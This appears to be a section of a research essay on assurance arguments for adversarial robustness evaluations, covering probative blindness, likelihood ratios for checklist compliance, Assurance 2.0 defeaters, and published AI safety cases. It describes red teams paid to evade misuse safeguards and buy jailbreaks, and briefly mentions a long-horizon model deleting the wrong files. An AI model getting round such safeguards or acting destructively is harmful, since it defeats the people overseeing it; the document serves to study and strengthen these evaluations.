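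The 787 case shows how such confidence can spread. In 2006 the battery's maker, GS Yuasa, drove a nail through one cell to cause a short circuit. From this single documented test, it concluded that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others. Thales, which designed the battery system, used GS Yuasa's figures in its risk analysis, Boeing relied on Thales, and the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's work, so the four apparent layers of checking rested largely on that one test. The risk analysis put the chance of a cell venting smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours. Two incidents followed in the first 52,000 hours, a rate nearly 400,000 times higher.

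GS Yuasa also scanned every battery for manufacturing defects, but the resolution was too low to detect them. More scans at that resolution would not have helped, just as doubling the number of PGD steps doesn't help when the gradient is zero.

On the Deepwater Horizon, the crew tested the well's cement seal by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. The pressure rose again, which they should have read as a sign of a leak. They decided instead that fluid around the pipe was squeezing it, and accepted a good reading from another pipe. Verma and Swami made a similar mistake on a much smaller scale when they read a failed large-budget test as a pass.

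Rae and Alexander use three criteria to recognise probative blindness:

1. A specific safety activity took place at a particular time.
2. People intended it, or believed it, to provide new information about safety.
3. The beliefs of the people making the decisions did not change as a result.

Accident cases also needed a link between the activity and a cause of the accident. The criteria exclude tests that nobody ran, poster campaigns that were never meant to inform decisions, and warnings that people understood but failed to act on.

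The third criterion is hard to apply because a sound test of a safe system also leaves beliefs unchanged. It identifies a problem only when there was something to find, and in these cases people learned that only afterwards. Rae and Alexander accept that the mechanisms they describe are visible only in hindsight. They chose four accidents that had been thoroughly investigated and were known to involve a problem with beliefs about safety, so the cases can't show how common the phenomenon is.

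For a test that hasn't yet gone wrong, it is more useful to ask whether the result would have been different if the danger had been present. Uesato and colleagues set a very similar standard for robustness evaluations. Robustness researchers can sometimes answer this question in advance with the binarization test.

Rae and Alexander cautiously hypothesize that seven conditions produce probative blindness. Several of them fit a developer testing their own defense, who already believes that it works, counts a test that finds nothing as a success, and would find it hard to start again if the test found something. Another condition is a shift in aim from safety to compliance. The L2L checklist appendix, which describes the defense in response to the item on the attacker, looks like a mild case.

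### What carries over to adversarial robustness

DO-178C governs how people build software, while the 2019 checklist governs how they test a defense. A requirements review can make an aircraft safer by removing a bug, but a convergence check changes the classifier only if the developer acts on the result. So the best argument for prescribed processes, that a disciplined process removes known errors, applies to the checklist only for errors in the evaluation. It has some force there, since known checks would have exposed several of the failed evaluations described earlier.

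The argument about rare failures changes when there is an intelligent attacker. Suppose a program has ten faults, each of which causes a failure once in a million hours of ordinary use. A process that removes nine of them makes failures in ordinary use ten times rarer. But an attacker will search for the tenth fault instead of waiting for ordinary use to trigger it. Removing the other nine may lengthen the search, but if the search is automatic and takes few resources, the attacker may succeed nearly as often as before.

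Evaluations have a similar weakness. One badly chosen objective was enough to undo Roth and colleagues' otherwise careful test of their detector.

A standard's age also matters. The aviation industry has revised its software standard three times since 1982, with a growing record of software in service to draw on. Rushby thought such standards suit novel problems and methods less well, and most problems and methods in adversarial robustness have been novel. The 2019 checklist, for example, could not have included a warning about the adjoint method that misled DiffPure's evaluators.

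Common Criteria has accredited laboratories and national authorities that review their work, whereas few people can audit a robustness evaluation and no comparable body accredits them. But accreditation hasn't removed the conflict of interest, since vendors still pay the laboratories. Janovsky and colleagues add that the laboratories' steps, tools and results are often confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. Tests are easier to repeat when a robustness paper comes with public code and a trained model. Evaluations of commercial language models are closer to Common Criteria in this respect. They can also go out of date in the same way, because a certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, and a chatbot's developer may change the model the week after it is evaluated.

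Robustness researchers have one large advantage over aviation engineers because they can attack defenses to test whether a checklist works, while nobody can crash aircraft to test whether DO-178C does. The study of compliant evaluations outlined earlier would be a planned version of the experiment that Graydon and Holloway describe. It is possible only where developers give outsiders enough access to mount a serious attack.

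## What weight and what place can compliance have in an assurance argument?

A compliant evaluation can still be wrong, so compliance can't prove a robustness claim, but it may make the claim more probable. How much more depends on how often evaluations of strong defenses comply compared with evaluations of weak ones. If the rates are about the same, a reader learns almost nothing about a defense's robustness from knowing that its evaluation complied.

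### How far compliance should move a belief

The likelihood ratio measures this comparison. It is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence *e* if a claim *c* is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(e \mid c)}{P(e \mid \text{not } c)}$$

Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the evidence. A ratio of 1 changes nothing.

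Suppose that 10% of new defenses are robust, meaning that their true robust accuracy is at least what their developers claim. Suppose also that 80% of robust defenses and 40% of the others come with a compliant evaluation. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Out of 1,000 new defenses, 100 are robust, and 80 of those have compliant evaluations, as do 360 of the other 900. So 80 of the 440 defenses with compliant evaluations are robust, or about 18%, compared with 20 of the 560 without them, or about 4%.

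| Evidence (illustrative figures) | Share of robust defenses that have it | Share of other defenses that have it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of robustness with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, where many teams don't comply | 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% | 4% |
| Compliance, where nearly every team complies | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 10.5% | 5% |
| A pass on a test that somebody ran | 95% | 15% | 6.3 | 41% | 0.6% |

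The second row describes a field in which reviewers or customers require compliance. Careless teams then comply too, so compliance barely changes the estimate.

The third row is for a test that flawed evaluations usually fail, such as the binarization test, which checks whether the attack finds a planted adversarial example. The 15% is close to that test's record, since two of thirteen flawed evaluations passed it. The 95% is a guess, because nobody has tried the test on a sound evaluation of a strong defense. Even after a pass, the defense is more likely to fall short of its claim than to meet it.

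The starting probability matters as much as the evidence. A new variation on adversarial training should start with better odds than a new kind of defense, because most such variations have lost only a few points under later attacks. If a reader starts at 50%, compliance with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the chance to 67%, and the executed test raises it to 86%.

### Weighing evidence in Assurance 2.0

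Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, set out a stricter way of writing assurance arguments, in which evidence must discriminate between a claim and its opposite. They trace the idea to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Good measured the weight of evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that the weights of independent pieces add up. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a popular alternative by Kemeny and Oppenheim:

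$$\frac{P(e \mid c) - P(e \mid \text{not } c)}{P(e \mid c) + P(e \mid \text{not } c)}$$

This score is 0 for worthless evidence, 1 for evidence that can appear only if the claim is true, and negative for evidence against the claim. The three rows of the table score 0.33, 0.03 and 0.73. Non-compliance in the first row scores −0.5, and failing the executed test scores −0.89, so in both cases the unfavourable result is stronger evidence than the favourable one.

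Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these probabilities and accept "low", "medium" and "high". The benefit is that people have to ask how the evidence would look if the claim were false. In one of their examples, engineers trust a test oracle, which judges whether each output of a program is correct, because it worked well on the program's previous version. If the requirements have changed since then, this evidence is about as likely for a bad oracle as for a good one, so it has no weight. Similarly, an attack program's record of breaking ten older defenses has little or no weight when the new defense works differently.

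Another example is the claim that a system "passed N tests", which almost any system will eventually do if failures along the way don't count. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore replace it with a claim that the system handled N successive demands without a failure and had no other failures. The claim that an attack "converged" needs similar care, because an attack that never made progress would also show no further improvement.

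Checklist items also overlap. If three items each had a likelihood ratio of 2 and were independent, meeting all three would multiply the odds by 8 and raise a 10% chance to 47%. But a team that meets one item probably meets the others, so the real figure is lower. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, who applied Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI, give the rule for a second piece of evidence:

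$$\frac{P(c \mid e_1, e_2)}{P(c \mid e_1)} = \frac{P(e_2 \mid c, e_1)}{P(e_2 \mid e_1)}$$

A second piece of evidence helps most if it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but expected if the claim were also true. If doubling the number of PGD steps changed nothing, it would be no surprise if doubling it again changed nothing. A gradient-free attack could more easily have succeeded, so its failure adds more support.

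### Where process evidence attaches

In a later report, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) separate a "measured claim", which states what the evidence is, from a "useful claim", which states what it means. A "sideclaim" records the conditions under which the useful claim follows from the measured claim. For aircraft software, the measured claim might be that tests reached a certain coverage of the code, the useful claim that no part of the code is unreachable, and the sideclaim that engineers measured coverage on the code that runs.

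The same structure fits the earlier example of a developer who measures 47% robust accuracy and promises 45%. The 47% is the measured claim, the promise is the useful claim, and the sideclaim is that the attack missed an existing adversarial example on at most 2 images in 100. In Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation, confidence in the useful claim is the probability that it holds given the measured claim, multiplied by the confidence in the sideclaim. For robustness, the first factor is close to 1, because if the sideclaim holds, subtracting at most 2 points from 47% leaves at least 45%. Nearly all the doubt is therefore about the sideclaim, so compliance, if it belongs in the argument, belongs there as evidence for the sideclaim.

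Bloomfield and Rushby also use a model to show how process evidence can strengthen test evidence. In the model, an incorrect program passes its tests 33.07% of the time, largely because the oracle is poor. If assessors must first rate the specification as highly testable, a good oracle becomes more likely. An incorrect program then passes only 13.33% of the time, while a correct one passes slightly more often (99.45% instead of 98.53%). The likelihood ratio of a pass rises from about 3 to about 7.5, although the program has not changed. They say they "plucked from the air" the probabilities, so the example shows only how the mechanism works.

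### The view that compliance has no standing

Some people would leave compliance out of the argument altogether. The checklist comes with a warning against using it to judge an evaluation, and attacks completely broke the defense in The Odds are Odd, although the only recorded lapse in its evaluation was a badly chosen objective. Citing compliance could also do harm, because a buyer who reads "evaluated in accordance with the 2019 checklist" may stop asking whether anyone attacked the defense's weak point. That would be probative blindness, where an activity raises confidence without revealing much.

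Barrett and colleagues describe an indirect way to justify a probability, in which the developer shows adherence to a standard that defines the probability. They mention ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software as standards that set the appropriate rigor for each level of risk. No such standard exists for the most advanced AI systems or for adversarial robustness, so nobody can look up what failure rate a compliant evaluation corresponds to.

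Most of these points show that compliance isn't proof, but no single item of evidence in an assurance argument has to be. Measured accuracy isn't sufficient either, since it is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Anyone who accepts it as support for a robustness claim is already relying on process evidence about how hard the evaluators searched, such as "two experts attacked it for three months". To exclude process evidence consistently, they would have to reject every robustness claim that rests on attacks and accept only mathematical proofs. That position is coherent, but it would leave almost nothing to say about the safeguards on a large language model.

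The objection does hold against a bare statement that an evaluation complied with the checklist. A reader can't tell from it which items the developers met or who checked, and such statements may be as common for weak defenses as for strong ones. A bare statement deserves roughly the weight of the second row in the table.

### The view that compliance backs the measured result

On a more moderate view, compliance is a reason to believe the measured figure. The case for this follows from the fact that attacks only give an upper bound. Leaving aside sampling error, a robust defense always produces a good result, because an attack can't find adversarial examples that don't exist. A defense that isn't robust produces a good result only if the attack misses enough of them. Call the probability of that *m*, and let *p* be the chance of robustness before the test. Then the likelihood ratio of a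 good result is 1/*m*, and

$$P(\text{robust} \mid \text{good result}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,m}$$

Evidence about how the attack was run can help only by showing that *m* is small. If *p* is 10%, *m* has to be below about 0.6% before the chance of robustness reaches 95%, which means the attack can miss no more than about 6 in 1,000 of the defenses that fall short of their claims.

No one knows *m* for compliant evaluations, but the failures described earlier allow a rough guess. A strict auditor with the paper and the code could probably have caught seven of the ten failed evaluations examined in detail. If a typical evaluation let through 60% of weak defenses, a good result would raise the chance of robustness only from 10% to 16%. If strict compliance removed 70% of those misses, *m* would fall from 60% to 18%, and a good result would raise the chance to 38%.

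That is a real gain, and it makes the case for backing about as strong as the evidence allows. The seven-tenths figure comes from ten evaluations chosen because they had failed, and the calculation assumes that correcting each mistake would have exposed the weak defense. Critics can also point out that the remaining 18% consists of attacks nobody thought of, and that more compliance won't reduce it because compliance can only remove the kinds of miss that the checklist covers.

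So a developer has to say which doubt each check addresses, which gives an auditor a specific claim to dispute. A convergence check, for example, is a reason to think that the search didn't stop early, but it doesn't address masked gradients. Reporting that the evaluation met 23 of 25 items isn't specific enough, because the two missing items might be the ones that matter.

### The view that compliance is a gate

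A regulator might prefer to treat compliance as a gate, so that failing an item defeats the claim and passing only lets the argument continue. This is easy to administer and makes it hard to overstate what compliance shows. It also fits the table, where failing the executed test cuts the chance of robustness from 10% to 0.6%. Some failures are enough on their own to reject an evaluation, as SABRE's impossible accuracy at a budget of 0.5 was.

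A failed check usually weakens the evidence for a claim without showing that the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby call this an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater, such as a set of working adversarial examples, contradicts the claim. Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, for example, didn't meet every item on the checklist and still held up well. After a failed check, the correct verdict is that the developer hasn't shown robustness, and the developer can repair the evaluation and try again.

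Some checks would also make bad gates because good attacks fail them. Four of the stronger attacks that had broken published defenses didn't reach the 95% that the binarization test requires. Even a large-budget test can fail just because the developer kept a step size too small for the attack to reach the grey image. The best gates are requirements that any competent evaluation can meet after a simple correction. An attack should cover the complete defense, its success should not fall as the budget grows, and accuracy at a budget of 0.5 should be no better than guessing.

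Passing can also be substantial evidence. The chances after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how often each occurs, must average out to the chance before the test. In the third row of the table, 23% of defenses pass and 77% fail, and 0.23 × 41% plus 0.77 × 0.6% comes to about 10%. If a test fails many weak defenses, passing it must raise the chance. Passing adds little only when almost every defense passes.

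A successful gate may therefore lose its value as evidence over time. This is a problem if developers learn to choose an easier version of the test, which the binarization test allows to some extent. If they pass because they have fixed their attacks, the loss doesn't matter, since better attacks also lower *m*.

These three views conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different forms of compliance. A general statement of compliance carries almost no weight. A few basic requirements work well as gates, and the remaining checks can support a measured result if each one addresses a particular doubt.

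### A fragment for a deployed classifier

Suppose a company deploys the CIFAR-10 classifier that scored 47%. Since a later attack can easily lower that score by 3 or 4 points, the company promises 40% instead of 45%. The details below are invented.

1. **Claim.** Until 31 March 2027, release 3.2 of the classifier will correctly label at least 40% of photographs like those in the test set, when an attacker who knows everything about it can change each color value by up to 8 levels.
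2. **Measured result.** In September 2026, 47% of 10,000 test photographs survived every attack, counted image by image.
3. **Sideclaim.** The attacks missed an existing adversarial example on at most 6 photographs in 100. This leaves one point for sampling error.

The sideclaim holds only if the company can answer the doubts about it. The table lists these doubts as defeaters, with the check that addresses each one.

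| Defeater | Check | Answer on file |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers knew too little | Full access to the complete defense | Two outside experts had the code and weights, and attacked everything from the uploaded file to the final label |
| The search stopped early | Convergence check | Doubling both the steps and the restarts broke 9 more photographs out of 10,000 |
| The gradients are masked | Gradient-free and transfer attacks | They broke 14 photographs that PGD had missed, and all 14 count as broken |
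| The attack code has a bug | Large-budget test | Accuracy was 3% at 128 levels, and a separate program confirmed that every altered image was within its budget |
| The attack can't find examples that exist | Binarization test (not on the 2019 list) | The attack found 97 of 100 planted examples, and random guessing found 2 |
| Standard attacks miss this defense's weak point | Attack tailored to the defense | The experts' log lists eleven ideas about how the defense might fail, with the result of an attack based on each |
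| The tested model isn't the deployed one | Released code and model | The two files are identical |
| An untried attack exists | None | Open |

The company gets no credit for the number of rows. If it hasn't run a check, the corresponding defeater stays visibly open. The last defeater always stays open, because no test can rule out an attack that nobody has imagined.

The sixth row deserves the closest look because the log shows that people tried to break this particular defense, which is the main thing a checklist can't verify. It doesn't show that their eleven ideas were good. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a different team build a "countercase", an argument that the main claim is false, because a team with another viewpoint may raise unexpected doubts. For a classifier, that team would mostly write attacks. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that people from outside the company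 look for flaws in the safety case.

### How much doubt is left

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that Goodenough and colleagues proposed scoring such a table by writing the number of resolved doubts, or defeaters, next to the total, which here would be 7|8. Confidence should grow with each resolved doubt, but the method doesn't define by how much. It counts a mismatched file and an unknown attack equally, so 7|8 makes the argument look much stronger than it is.

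Another way is to add up the doubts. The probability that at least one defeater holds can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose an assessor gives each of the seven answered defeaters a 2% chance of holding despite its answer, and the open one 30%. The sum is 44%, so confidence in the claim is at least 56%. If the company perfected all seven answers, the guaranteed confidence would rise only to 70%. More work on the checklist can't help much, but another month of attacks by a new team might reduce the 30%.

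For a small fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components, Barrett and colleagues found that they needed 99.3% confidence in every component to reach 95% overall. They doubted that anyone could justify such figures for judgments about the future. Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending this way of combining confidence for general use, because it always gives very low confidence at the top of a large argument, almost regardless of its content. It is still useful for finding where most of the doubt is. Practitioners seem wary of quantified confidence in general. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, in which 13 viewed it negatively and only one positively.

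Assurance 2.0 allows some doubts to remain in a finished argument, but only if their risk is negligible, or minor and manageable. Bloomfield and Rushby judge this risk by combining the chance that the doubt is justified with its worst consequences. Given the record of overturned evaluations, the chance that an untried attack exists is not negligible. Whether the fragment is acceptable therefore depends on what happens if the classifier fails. The company can accept the doubt if the classifier sorts holiday photographs, but if the classifier is the only thing stopping a dangerous upload, the company needs another safeguard or a human reviewer, however good its checklist answers are.

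The company could also promise less. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that lowering a claim can increase confidence in it. Promising 30% accuracy instead of 40% would be safer for a model based on adversarial training, because later attacks usually lower the accuracy of such models by a few points. It would be little safer for a new kind of defense, because later attacks have often reduced the accuracy of those almost to zero. The safest claim is that two named experts with full access failed to get accuracy below 47% in four weeks. Later discoveries would not make that claim false, but buyers would have to judge its value for themselves.

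### When the argument expires

The claim in the fragment expires on 31 March 2027, a date chosen by judgment, about six months after the tests. DiffPure's reported figure stood for only about a year, so a period of a year or two would be hard to defend for a new kind of defense. A longer period might be reasonable for a well-studied one.

Some events should end the claim's validity sooner. The company would have to repeat the evaluation within 30 days, or withdraw the claim, if any of the following happened:

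- The company changes the model or any step that processes the image.
- Someone publishes an attack that takes more than 5 points off a defense of the same type.
- Someone finds an error in the attack software that the evaluation used.
- An outsider submits adversarial examples that the original attacks missed.

A named person has to watch for the second and third events, or the triggers will have no effect. If outsiders break more than 7 additional photographs in every 100 across the test set, the claim itself is false, at least for that set, and the company should withdraw it immediately.

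An expiry date also helps when a checklist goes out of date. For example, evaluators who repeated DiffPure's tests a year later could have used newer advice. But an expiry date does not protect against an attacker who finds a new attack method first and keeps it secret.

### What published safety cases accept

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI as being at an early stage. The published examples differ mainly in what counts as evidence that an evaluation was strong enough.

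AMLAS, a method from the University of York for machine-learning components in machines such as cars, is the closest thing to a prescribed process. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) combines a process for generating evidence with ready-made patterns for the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, and lists six stages that produce 34 pieces of safety evidence.

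AMLAS gives process evidence a definite place from the beginning. This is better than a list of answers in an appendix because the developers have to connect each item to a claim and consider the larger system around the component. But the complete set of 34 items shows only that the developers did the work at each stage. A reader still has to examine the tests to judge whether they could have found a dangerous failure.

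The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) takes a looser approach. It defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe in one specific setting, whether during training or after release. The institute has planned a series of safety case sketches for models more advanced than today's, focused on loss of control and autonomy. The definition sets no standard for evidence, so each argument has to justify its own.

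### A safety case built on the quality of the red team

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) build a detailed safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Several of them worked at the UK institute, and the paper follows the institute's five steps for evaluating safeguards. The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the expected harm from misuse above some threshold.

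The evaluation measures effort rather than success rate. Red-team members try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how many each person fulfills over time. A separate team estimates how much time an attacker would lose to account bans. The developer then converts the time into risk. Suppose a novice using an assistant without safeguards would make 120 requests over 60 days and have a 5% chance of causing the harm. If getting around the safeguards for those requests takes another 40 days, the novice reaches the same 5% chance on day 100 in the model. Fewer people will persist that long, so the risk falls.

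All of this depends on the red team being good enough, because a weak team would take longer and make the safeguards look better. Clymer and colleagues therefore argue that its members are more competent on average than individual novice attackers, and at least as well equipped and motivated. The evidence they propose is as follows:

- The company hires contractors for their record in evading safeguards.
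- It pays them large sums for succeeding, and they own no shares in the company.
- They have at least as much information and as many resources as a real novice would.
- The company doesn't train its safeguards on the team's attempts, except through the same routine patching that users would face.

Every item on this list is process evidence. The last item guards against the selection effect that also inflates results for image defenses when developers keep testing against the same attacks. Clymer and colleagues include neither a planted weakness nor a convergence check as evidence of the team's competence. At four other points in the argument, the only evidence is "Expert assessment".

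Clymer and colleagues compare the red team with novices, which is easier to defend than a claim to have found the best attack. It is reasonable to think that paid specialists can do whatever a lone beginner can. But beginners don't have to work alone, because one skilled person can publish a jailbreak for everyone to use. Clymer and colleagues account for this by having the red team continue after the release, when it may search the internet and buy jailbreaks as real attackers would. If the evaluation forecasts that risk will cross the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

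Clymer and colleagues test that month with a simulation in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. With their example settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a month is short enough. They call the month arbitrary and the model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but the simulation is a better basis for a deadline than the six months in the classifier fragment, because it depends on how quickly harm could follow. The method fails if someone could do serious damage within days of finding a jailbreak, because a month would then be far too long. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats for future work. They describe the result as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification".

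Barrett and colleagues give an example of how genuine procedural evidence can fail to support a claim. One claim in their hypothetical safety case is that the developer can take a dangerous system offline within seven days of detecting a new type of cyberattack. Part of the evidence is a successful test of the emergency procedure. The test supports the claim only if it reflected real conditions, and the example includes a defeater stating that staff won't follow the procedure under pressure. If the defeater is true, the test record is still accurate, but the company has much less reason to rely on it.

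### Checking an evaluation against what happens later

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is not a safety case, but it describes a different kind of evidence. During limited internal use of a model that could work for long periods, the company saw new kinds of failure that its existing evaluations had missed, and it paused access. It then built adversarial tests from those incidents, improved the model, added monitoring of whole tasks and restored limited access.

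OpenAI says that a useful evaluation should resemble real use, including how long the model works on a task. It also reports that better results on the incident-based tests led to safer behavior in production. This evidence supports an evaluation more strongly than a record of how people ran it, because it compares the test with what it was supposed to predict. However, OpenAI checked its own work, and the method can't start until some failures have happened.

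For robustness against deliberate attackers, the same comparison is harder to make. A company notices when its model deletes the wrong files, but a successful attacker has good reason to hide. A fall in reported incidents could therefore mean that the safeguards are working or that attackers are hiding better. Bug bounties partly solve this problem by paying people to report what they find, which gives the developer a direct measure of how much the original tests missed.
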